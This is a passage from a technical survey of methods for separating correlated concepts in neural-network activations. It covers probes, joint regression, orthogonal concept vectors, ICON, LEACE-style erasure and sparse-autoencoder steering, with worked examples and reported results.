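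Balancing cannot recover what the network did not learn. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* gives an encouraging example of a network whose training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds. However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

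Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, explain when to expect worse. They analyse a two-layer linear network in which both features predict the label, each with some noise. The network minimises its training loss by giving the intended feature a share of the weight equal to

(misleading feature's noise variance) / (sum of both noise variances)

If the intended feature's noise has twice the standard deviation of the misleading feature's, this share is only one fifth. A new last layer must then amplify the weak signal for the intended feature, which also amplifies the misleading one. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird always matches the label, while the background doesn't match it 5% of the time.

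The choice of layer may also matter. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and that refitting on features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy.

### Subclasses from a taxonomy

*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) groups ImageNet's 1,000 classes using WordNet, a taxonomy of word meanings. It finds that image networks learn to separate the broad groups early in training and the specific classes later.

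Subclasses can improve a probe for the broad concept. Suppose every dog shifts the activation by a common vector, and each of ten breeds adds its own perpendicular vector of the same length. If 90% of the positives are bulldogs, a difference-in-means probe for "dog" contains 0.9 of the bulldog vector. If the positives are spread evenly over the breeds, the probe contains 0.1 of each breed vector, and their sum is 0.32 times as long as a single breed vector.

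Researchers can also train one probe per subclass. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this for 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. For each kind, they took ten prompts from a collection of harmful questions and trained a linear probe to distinguish them from ten prompts in Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The probes used the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every token and were about 90% accurate on held-out data, though with so few prompts this is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones. The researchers then combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores. On another set of harmful prompts and school maths problems, the combined probes' accuracy averaged 65% across layers.

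Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a nearly one-dimensional subspace.

The choice of safe prompts offers another explanation. In the additive model, a difference-in-means probe for subclass *k* is

probe *k* = *h* + *s*ₖ + *d*

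where *h* is what all harmful requests share, *s*ₖ is specific to the subclass, and *d* is every other difference between the harmful questions and the Alpaca instructions, such as their topics and phrasing. Only *s*ₖ differs between probes. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to *h* + *d*, one direction reaches 95% whenever *h* + *d* is more than about four times as long as each of them. The result therefore shows that the probes share a large component, but not how much of it is harmfulness. Using the same ten safe prompts for every probe adds a shared random error as well, although this alone would give unrelated probes a cosine of only about 0.5, too little to explain the result.

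The study's other findings suggest that the probes mostly did not learn their own subclasses. When the researchers clustered the probes' weight vectors, the clusters matched the taxonomy's broader categories no better than chance. On a separate collection of text, the "weapon" probe at one layer and the "data theft" probe at another shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Probes also gave high scores to harmless sentences about a chef's kitchen "weapons" and a "threat" of thunderstorms.

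However, the shared direction must include harmfulness, or something else that affects whether the model refuses, as well as style. Steering Llama away from it raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, with a minor loss on general-knowledge questions.

Using different negative examples would separate the components. Training the "weapon" probe against the other 54 kinds of harmful request would cancel *h* and most of *d*, leaving mainly what is specific to weapons. To find *h*, a researcher could compare harmful and harmless questions on the same topics, such as how to build a bomb and how bomb disposal works. This turns the taxonomy back into crossed labels, one for topic and one for harm.

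### Subclasses found without labels

When nobody has labelled the overlapping concept, most methods look for examples that a biased classifier gets wrong. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, its mistakes should include many of the waterbirds on land. Project-Probe-Aggregate, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, works as follows for two classes:

1. **Project.** CLIP's text encoder converts "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" into vectors. The method removes the part of each image activation that lies in the span of these vectors, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. With much of the class information gone, this classifier depends more on the background.
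2. **Probe.** The biased classifier's mistakes stand in for the minority cells. Crossing the class with right or wrong gives four inferred groups, and a second linear classifier learns to predict them from the complete activations. During training, each group's score gets a bonus equal to the logarithm of the group's frequency. A group nine times as common as another gets an extra 2.2, so the weights don't have to account for how common it is.
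3. **Aggregate.** The weight vector for "waterbird" is the sum of the vectors for its two groups, and likewise for "landbird".

In the additive model, the last step removes the overlapping concept. If the four groups were the true cells and noise were equal in all directions, the vectors for A would sum to (*u* + *v*) + *u* and those for not-A would sum to *v* + 0. The difference is 2*u*, even if *u* and *v* are not perpendicular.

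This sum does not in general minimise the average error over the groups, although Zhu and colleagues state that it does. When *u* and *v* are 60 degrees apart, a probe along *u* has an average error of 10% over the four cells, compared with 7% for the discriminant on balanced cells. To minimise the error, a classifier has to add the groups' probabilities, whereas this method adds scores that correspond to their logarithms. However, 2*u* is the better answer for someone who wants the concept direction.

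The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 7.9% to 84.3% and on CelebA from 11.9% to 91.1%. Without the projection step, it reached 81.6% and 70.0%. With the true cells instead of inferred ones, it reached 86.8% and 91.5%.

Those results depend on several assumptions. The model must have a text encoder that maps class names into the same space as the activations, which CLIP has but an ordinary language model does not. The biased classifier's mistakes must come mainly from one overlapping concept, not from blurry images or wrong labels. The training data must contain some minority examples. The training examples need no cell labels, but the validation examples do, because Zhu and colleagues chose between models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

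Other methods find the groups differently. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) identifies majority and minority groups by how examples cluster, then samples evenly from them. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically builds balanced groups of texts using logical expressions, so a person can read the rule that defines each group. LaBonte and colleagues select held-out images on which the finished network and an earlier version of it disagree. Refitting on these images gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% on CelebA, ten points higher than balancing the classes.

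### Wrong, missing and impossible cells

Small errors in subclass labels can undo much of the balancing, because a small share of a large cell can contain as many examples as a small cell. Suppose 10% of the labels for B are wrong in the set of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples. The cell labelled "only A" then contains 45 examples that belong there and 45 from the large cell with both concepts. If the researcher gives the four labelled cells equal weight, δ falls only from 0.8 to 0.49. It falls to 0.32 with 5% of the labels wrong, and to 0.08 with 1% wrong.

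The groups that Project-Probe-Aggregate infers are much less accurate than that. On Waterbirds, it found 80% of the examples in the worst-performing group, but only 44% of the examples it assigned to that group belonged there. The method still came within 3 points of its result with true cells. Its errors are presumably not random. If the biased classifier gets a waterbird on water wrong, the background may hardly look like water, and the image then serves nearly as well as a true minority example.

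An empty cell is harder to correct for, because reweighting cannot replace missing examples. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise the shape of an object held by a robot arm, leaving out some combinations of shape and colour. When the training images covered a third of the combinations, accuracy on a balanced test set was 31.9% with ordinary training and 31.2% with group DRO. When they covered five sixths, it was 83.1% and 82.2%. Accuracy was close to the share of combinations in the training data, which suggests that the networks failed on nearly all the others. The paper's own method reached 60% and 98%, mostly because it started from a network pretrained without labels. A probe on a pretrained network may likewise work despite an empty cell if the additive model holds, as the earlier comparison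 of two-cell and three-cell designs showed.

Some cells are empty because one concept entails another. Every bulldog is a dog, so P(dog | bulldog) is always 1, and δ for a bulldog probe is zero only if all the negatives are dogs too. A probe trained on those examples distinguishes bulldogs from other dogs, but it may classify a cat as a bulldog. If two concepts entail each other, only two cells can contain examples, and no choice of examples will separate the concepts.

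### Forty labels and a trillion cells

Each additional yes-or-no label doubles the number of cells. CelebA's 40 labels define 2⁴⁰ cells, or about 1.1 trillion, and its 202,599 photographs can fill at most about one in every five million. Even if the photographs were spread evenly, there would be enough for 50 per cell with at most 11 labels.

In practice, researchers cross the target with one other label at a time. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, has one label for toxicity and eight for the groups of people mentioned. Crossing them all would give 512 cells. The standard test instead uses 16 overlapping cells, such as toxic comments that mention women, and reports the lowest accuracy among them. This test can miss a failure that occurs only when a comment mentions two groups.

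For difference-in-means probes, the additive model suggests that pairs are enough. With 39 other concepts, the probe is

*u* + δ₁*v*₁ + δ₂*v*₂ + … + δ₃₉*v*₃₉

so it recovers *u* once all 39 gaps are zero, whether or not the trillion cells are equal. Balancing one pair at a time does not achieve this, because the weights that close the gap for "man" may widen the one for "beard". The 39 gaps have to reach zero under a single set of weights, and every correlation still needs some photographs that break it.

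## Fitting directions for several concepts at once

A regression can separate overlapping concepts without reweighting the examples. The researcher fits the directions for all the labelled concepts together, rather than training one probe per concept, so that each label accounts for its own part of the activation.

### Regressing activations on all the labels

A joint regression predicts the activation from the labels, by choosing the baseline, *u* and *v* that minimise

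Σ ‖*h* − baseline − *a·u* − *b·v*‖²

over all the examples. Under the additive model, this recovers *u* and *v* on average, even from very skewed cells. To see why, start with the two difference-in-means probes. The probe for A is *u* + δ_A*v* and the probe for B is *v* + δ_B*u*, where δ_A and δ_B are the two gaps. These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

*u* = (probe for A − δ_A · probe for B) / (1 − δ_A·δ_B)

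In the set of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples, both gaps are 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (*v* + 0.8*u*) from *u* + 0.8*v* leaves 0.36*u*, and dividing by 0.36 gives *u*.

In effect, the regression compares examples that differ in A but agree on B. Its estimate of *u* is a weighted average of two differences, mean(both) − mean(B only) and mean(A only) − mean(neither). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends computing Pattern-CAVs within a single target class.

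On the invented photographs, the regression gives 97% of the weight to the comparison among men, which includes 78 neckties, and 3% to the comparison among women, which includes two. The estimate's random error is about a third as large as it would be if the cells were weighted equally. This gain depends on the assumption that a necktie shifts the activation in the same way whether a man or a woman wears it.

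*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tests a joint regression and other methods on networks trained with synthetic images. Some of the labelled concepts had no effect on the images but correlated with concepts that did. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance scores of the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but did not grow this way with the joint regression. The regression scores for irrelevant concepts were above zero even without any correlation, probably because the score squares each coefficient, so random errors don't cancel.

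### What breaks the regression

The regression can only separate labelled concepts. Suppose 40% of the men in neckties have beards, compared with 20% of the other men and none of the women. If the regression has labels for neckties and men but not for beards, its necktie direction still includes about 0.19 times the beard direction. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Wrong labels have a similar effect. If 10% of the labels for B are wrong in the set of 450, 50, 50 and 450, the estimate for A is *u* + 0.49*v*, the same as after balancing the mislabelled cells.

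If the concepts interact, the estimate for neckties also includes 97% of the interaction vector, so it mostly describes neckties on men. The researcher can add a third regression term for examples with both concepts. The estimate of *u* then becomes mean(A only) − mean(neither), and for neckties the first mean comes from only the two photographs of women wearing them.

Labels that are nearly identical cause a different problem. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

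1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the labels. At 0.33, the correlation of neckties and men in CelebA, the factor is only 1.1. It is 2.8 at 0.8, which is the correlation of heavy makeup and lipstick, and 50 at 0.99. With more than two concepts, *r*² is the share of a label's variance that all the other labels together can predict. When two labels are identical, the regression can estimate *u* + *v* but not how to divide it.

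### Penalising overlap between directions

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, by Erogullari, Lapuschkin, Samek and Pahde, takes a geometric approach. It keeps a separate Pattern-CAV loss for each concept and adds a penalty when the vectors are not perpendicular:

loss = Σᵢ ‖*Z* − *t*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ − *b*ᵢ‖² + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The first part is the Pattern-CAV loss, where *Z* holds the activations, one per row; *t*ᵢ holds the labels for concept *i*, coded as 1 and −1; *w*ᵢ is the concept's CAV; and *b*ᵢ is a constant. In the second part, *CC*ᵀ is the table of cosine similarities between the CAVs, and *I* is what that table would be if the CAVs were all perpendicular, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

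A researcher can also choose pairs of concepts and multiply their entries in the penalty by β before squaring. A β above 1 separates the concepts in each pair more strictly, and a β below 1 lets them overlap more.

The penalty can remove δ*v* even though the loss for each concept uses only that concept's labels. Expanding the squares shows that the joint regression's loss contains the separate losses plus cross terms, each proportional to *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ. When all the vectors are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish, and the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses only by a constant. So if the network's own directions are perpendicular and the penalty is strictly enforced, the method finds the same directions as a joint regression, however large the gaps are.

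When α is very large, the penalty dominates and the optimiser can produce arbitrary perpendicular vectors. Erogullari and colleagues therefore monitor AUROC during training and suggest stopping when either the average AUROC or the largest drop for any one concept crosses a threshold.

### Results on faces and synthetic birds

They tested the method on the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet18, starting from ordinary Pattern-CAVs and training for 300 passes through the data. The datasets were CelebA, which has 40 labels, and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which they gave each type of beak a 70% chance of appearing with a particular type of tail. For the first beak and its usual tail, this gives a δ of 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55.

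On both datasets, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, while average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual concepts in VGG16 on CelebA, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC and "Young" lost the most. The researchers tested values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave nearly perpendicular vectors with a high AUROC, and larger values sharply reduced AUROC.

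These scores are weak evidence of whether the directions are correct. The penalty favors perpendicular vectors, so they would become perpendicular even if the network's directions were not. On test data with the usual skew, AUROC is nearly the same for *u* and *u* + 0.8*v*. With more noise, the tilted direction would score higher, so a rule that stops training when AUROC falls could stop it just as the CAV was improving.

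### Inserting a necktie and removing a timestamp

The tests that change activations are more informative. In the first, Erogullari and colleagues added necktie vectors to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that encodes a face image and reconstructs the image from the code. Adding the ordinary CAV produced a necktie but also a mustache and eyeglasses, while adding the orthogonal CAV produced a necktie and changed the rest of the face much less. They support this with example images but no measurement over many faces.

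In the second test, the researchers pasted a timestamp onto 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. To stop the network from relying on the timestamp, they subtracted the part of each activation that lay along the timestamp CAV. With an ordinary CAV, accuracy rose slightly on photographs with timestamps but dropped significantly on clean photographs. With the orthogonal CAV, accuracy was high on both.

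The loss on clean photographs is probably due more to hair than to the box. Timestamps were 80 times as common on photographs of blond people, so the ordinary timestamp CAV must have contained much of the direction for blond hair, which the network needed for its task.

Both tests compare orthogonal CAVs only with CAVs fitted one at a time. Comparing them with a joint regression on the same labels would show whether the improvement requires orthogonal directions or just a method that takes the other concepts into account.

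### When the directions should not be perpendicular

The argument for perpendicular directions is that a layer has many more neurons than there are labelled concepts, so every concept can have a direction perpendicular to the others. Uselis and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.1 between properties in image models, which also suggests that perpendicular directions are often a good approximation.

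But a network may not use perpendicular directions even when it has room for them, as the circle of months showed. If *u* and *v* have a cosine of 0.5, no perpendicular pair can match both. When the concepts are equally common, the penalty turns each vector 15 degrees away from its concept's direction, to about *u* − 0.27*v* and *v* − 0.27*u*. Adding the first vector to an activation inserts A but also removes some of B. It is also still affected by B when used to detect A, because a detector that ignores B would need the direction *u* − 0.5*v*.

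The penalty still reduces the error on the skewed set, where an unpenalised CAV would be *u* + 0.8*v*, but it makes the CAV worse on a balanced set, where the unpenalised CAV was already correct.

Some labels overlap by definition. For example, CelebA labels both "No Beard" and "Goatee", and a goatee is a beard. A direction for "No Beard" that is perpendicular to "Goatee" would leave out part of what the label means. Researchers could use a small β for such pairs, but they would have to decide which pairs should overlap.

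*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) avoids this problem by learning two vectors per concept, one that detects the concept and one that describes how it shifts the activation. Its penalty makes each detector perpendicular to the other concepts' shifts, while allowing the shifts to overlap. For example, if two concepts' shifts are unit vectors *u* and *v* 60 degrees apart, the detectors *u* − 0.5*v* and *v* − 0.5*u* satisfy this condition exactly.

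### Dividing shared variance

Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that instead measures how much of a layer's variance each concept accounts for. If two correlated concepts could both explain the same variance, there is no unique way to divide it between them, so every method needs a rule for dividing it.

The table applies four rules to invented examples in which two labels, A and B, have a correlation of 0.8 and together explain half the variance of a neuron. In one case the neuron responds only to A, and in the other it responds equally to A and B.

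| Rule | Responds only to A | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|
| Each label alone | A 50%, B 32% | A 45%, B 45% |
| Only what the other label cannot explain | A 18%, B 0% | A 5%, B 5% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | A 34%, B 16% | A 25%, B 25% |
| Stronger label first (ICON) | A 50%, B 0% | A 45%, B 5% |

ICON applies the last rule to a whole layer in four steps:

1. It uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of labels that have the highest possible covariance. The labels include the outcome that the network predicts.
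2. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. Within each pair, it ranks the labels by their squared weights and adds them to a regression in that order. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the labels before it did not explain.
4. It adds up each label's credit over all the pairs and reports the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

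In the table, ICON is correct when the neuron responds only to A. When the neuron responds to both, ICON attributes nearly all of the response to whichever label is slightly stronger. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms when screening a network for shortcuts.

Their simulation favours the rule. The synthetic images depended on 15 concepts and one hidden signal, all independent of each other. The correlated extra concepts had no effect on the images, so the shared variance did belong to a single concept. ICON's average error, measured as the distance between the estimated and true shares (0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement), was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives.

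For the tests with known shortcuts, Rane and colleagues used skin-lesion photographs, adding a circular microscope border to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images and training a VGG-16 network on each version. At the output, the border's share of the variance that ICON assigned to labels rose from about 0 to 43%. They also took the network trained without the border and tested it on photographs in which border and melanoma had a correlation of up to 0.94. ICON gave the border a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, while the border's share of the linear probes' scores reached 12%.

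ICON indicated that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans was relying mainly on the person's sex. The network's accuracy fell from 60% to 53% when the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. The retraining was an important check because the ranking rule could have attributed variance to sex that was due to drinking.

The share that ICON leaves unexplained was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-lesion networks, which may reflect missing concepts or nonlinear encoding. ICON also doesn't provide a direction for each concept, because each of its vectors corresponds to a weighted mixture of labels.

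### Erasing one concept when another overlaps

Other methods use labels to remove a concept from activations. The standard linear one is LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed to make the smallest change that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. It does so by making the average activation the same with and without the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE replaces each activation with

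*h* − *d* · (*w*·(*h* − mean)) / (*w*·*d*)

where *d* is the difference in means and *w* is the discriminant's weight vector. The readout weights thus determine how much to remove, and the pattern determines the direction in which to remove it.

LEACE does far less damage to activations than null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, while null-space projection deleted 360 and still left some of that information. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from representations of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

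Erasing a concept does more harm when it overlaps strongly with one we want to keep. Suppose we erase A from the skewed set of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples. LEACE removes the direction *u* + 0.8*v*, and the only linear information left about either concept is the score along *v* − 0.8*u*. The table compares this with removing only *u*, which leaves the score along *v*.

| Example contains | Left after LEACE | Left after removing only *u* |
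|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 |
| Only B | 1.0 | 1 |
| Only A | −0.8 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, the average score is 0.1 both with and without A, as intended. But a linear classifier for B is now right only 64% of the time, compared with 95% if we remove only *u*. A is also still easy to detect if we know whether B is present. Among examples with B, those without A average 1.0 and those with A average 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.93 with the usual noise.

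He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If a score distinguishes B from not-B and contains no other information about A, its average still differs between A and not-A, because B is more common with A. LEACE requires those averages to be equal. When two labels are associated, therefore, no method can make A linearly undetectable both in the whole population and within each value of B without also destroying the linear signal for B.

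A proposed variant, TC-LEACE, hides A only within each value of B. It removes the covariance between activations and A separately among examples with B and among examples without B. In the additive model, both covariances point along *u*, so TC-LEACE produces the last column of the table. A remains detectable to the extent that B predicts it.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays, with chest tubes as the concept to erase and collapsed lungs as the one to keep. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the gap is 0.77. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays.

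| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network for collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear attacker for tube, given the diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best attacker for tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made collapsed lungs harder for a linear probe to detect in patients with a tube than in patients without one, as in the invented example. A small neural network could still detect them almost as well as before, because LEACE only hides information from linear probes. For the same reason, neither method stopped the best attacker, which could be nonlinear.

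*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) addresses nonlinear information by following LEACE with repeated small changes guided by a nonlinear probe. It restricts these changes to directions in which nearby natural activations vary, to protect other concepts without labels for them. However, the probe learns from the same skewed labels, so its guidance can still reflect the overlapping concept.

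SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues that preserves the covariance with a second label, does not avoid the conflict either. On the X-rays, linear readers refitted after SPLICE scored within 0.009 of those refitted after LEACE. Leaving the rest of the network fixed, Holstege and colleagues also tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype, as with "plumber", while preserving factual cues, as in "waitress". Both methods largely removed the effect of stereotypes, but they also changed the effect of factual cues. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE lowered this factor to 12.1, and SPLICE raised it to 24.3. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE lowered it from 19.0 to 7.7, and SPLICE lowered it to 13.4.

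TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong association between the concepts. Across 85 pairs of CelebA labels, most of them weakly associated, it reduced the loss mainly for the most strongly associated third, and its average advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also needs enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (AUROC 0.65 versus 0.61).

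## Whether concepts that can be read separately can be changed separately

When researchers added an ordinary necktie CAV to a face, the face also got a mustache. A skewed probe set can cause such side effects, but so can adding a direction that detects its concept perfectly. Suppose that *u* and *v*, the directions for "necktie" and "man", are 60 degrees apart, and that later layers read each concept without interference from the other. The detector *u* − 0.5*v* responds to neckties and not to men. But adding it to an activation inserts a necktie and removes half of "man", whereas adding *u* would change only the necktie.

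SAE features can have a similar problem. After absorption, a "necktie" feature might fire only on neckties, but turning it up would also add some of the concept "man".

### Detection, selectivity and additivity

"Separate" can therefore mean at least three things:

- Specific detection: a feature responds to one concept and to no other.
- Selective steering: changing a feature changes one concept and no other.
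- Additivity: changing two features together has the same effect as the sum of changing each alone.

Additive steering effects are weak evidence that the steering vectors are selective. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular, adding *u* + 0.8*v* raises A by 1 and B by 0.8, and adding *v* + 0.8*u* does the reverse. Adding both raises A and B by 1.8 each, which is the sum of the separate effects, yet neither vector is selective. In a purely linear network, steering effects always add up, however entangled the directions are.

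In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested all three properties on sentences whose concepts they controlled. They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science.

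They oversampled positive science sentences until the two labels had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. They then used these sentences to train probes and SAEs on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Both language models stayed frozen, so only the training data for the probes and SAEs changed. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

### How well the features detected each concept

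Their main measure of detection is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, such as "science", they found the SAE feature whose activation correlated most with the label in the training sentences, then measured the same correlation on the test sentences and averaged the results. For probes, they used the score of the probe trained on that value instead of a feature's activation. A mean of 1 means every concept value has a feature or probe that correlates perfectly with its label.

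The probes' coefficients held steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, but they stayed well above the SAEs' up to about 0.9. When the researchers instead correlated past tense with passive voice, the probes again did best, and their scores dropped sharply from 0.9.

The probes may have been tilted even if the coefficient was steady. In the additive model with perpendicular concepts of equal strength, tilting a probe from *u* to *u* + *tv* multiplies its correlation with A by 1/√(1 + *t*²), so a small tilt hardly changes the correlation. The table gives results for the linear discriminant with noise of 0.3 and equally common labels, for which δ equals the correlation.

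| Correlation in the probe set | Amount of *v* in the probe | Loss in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% |

At a correlation of 0.5, this probe is already right on 92% of examples in the minority cells and 97% in the majority cells. The threshold would also change with the noise and the relative strength of the concepts, so a correlation of 0.5 is not always safe.

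To find out why the SAEs scored lower, Mueller and colleagues used four more measures. Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept. Completeness is high if a single feature carries the information about a concept. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe that can use all the features, and explicitness is high if a simple probe is enough. The SAEs did well on everything except completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, a case of feature splitting. When probes could use only a limited number of SAE features, their performance generally levelled off at about ten features, but with the standard ReLU SAE it was still improving at 50.

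### SAEs trained on paired differences

One type of SAE kept a steady coefficient at every correlation, even 1. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train it on the difference between the activations of two texts. One pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which each involve five concepts but differ in only three. The autoencoder must reconstruct this difference using as few features as possible, without labels for which concepts changed.

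Sparsity matters because many sets of features could reconstruct the differences equally well. For example, one feature could stand for A + B and another for A − B. But when only A changes, this solution needs both features, whereas a solution with one feature per concept needs only one. Joshi and colleagues prove that the sparsest perfect reconstruction has one feature per concept, up to their order and scale, under these main assumptions:

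- The network encodes concepts linearly.
- No concept direction is a combination of the directions of other concepts that vary within pairs.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in every other varying concept.

The last assumption allows correlated concepts but rules out two concepts that always change together. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory predicts their result at a correlation of 1. But if science and positive sentiment were perfectly correlated, they would change together in every pair, and the guarantee would not apply. Their sampling procedure may explain the result. They say they sampled sentiment uniformly outside science, which would leave positive sentences about other subjects even if every science sentence was positive. The comparison with other SAEs is also confounded, because the paired-difference SAEs used the networks' final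 layer and the others used a middle layer.

### Steering changed several concepts at once

The detection results led Mueller and colleagues to expect selective steering. For each concept value, they took the SAE feature that correlated most with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then converted the features back into an activation and added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Probes on the final layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

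They define a feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

so a selectivity of 1 means that all the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of control tasks.) Independence is the same ratio from the concept's side. It compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the effects of the other concepts' features on it. The table gives the average selectivity, with the best feature in brackets. A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of its strongest features for each input.

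| SAE | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Paired differences | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Paired differences | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Average independence was also low, at 0.23 to 0.76. These ratios make the results look somewhat worse than they are, because the denominator sums seven to nine values and a shift in tense counts twice, as more past and as less present. The average side effect was about 40 to 50% as large as the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.29, and about 15% as large at 0.84.

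Selectivity did not consistently fall as the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so skew in the SAEs' training data cannot be the main cause of the side effects. The choice of feature doesn't explain them either, because when the researchers picked the features with the largest estimated influence on the final-layer probes, the effects grew but were slightly less selective.

Yet the effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the effects of steering two features separately predicted the effect of steering both together with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. This should follow from arithmetic alone for the paired-difference SAEs, because the steering and the linear probes act on the same layer. Arithmetic doesn't guarantee it for the other SAEs, where half the network lies between the steering and the measurement. The result there means researchers can predict the combined effect of steering two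 features, including side effects, from the effects of steering each one.

### What the measurements leave open

Mueller and colleagues steered only with SAE features and used the probes only for measurement. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether steering along a probe's weight vector, a difference in means or a jointly fitted direction would be more selective. One SAE feature also covers only part of a concept that is spread over ten features, so steering all ten might have different side effects.

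The measuring probes may also have exaggerated the side effects. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But setting a feature to five times its highest activation produces activations unlike any the probes were trained on, and a tense probe might respond to them even if the model's output would not change tense. The paper includes only a few examples of generated text. In one, the researchers steered Gemma towards science with an SAE trained on perfectly correlated data, and the story began with a "brave little girl" who had a heart condition. With an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, the story was also medical but did not include "brave".

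*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used the same set of directions to detect and steer behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations, logistic regression detected whether the stakes were high slightly better than the difference in means, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.74. But steering with the difference in means had a much larger effect on the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a conversation had high stakes. At the highest steering strength, it moved this judgement by 1.34 times the normal difference between low- and high-stakes conversations, compared with 0.32 times for logistic regression.

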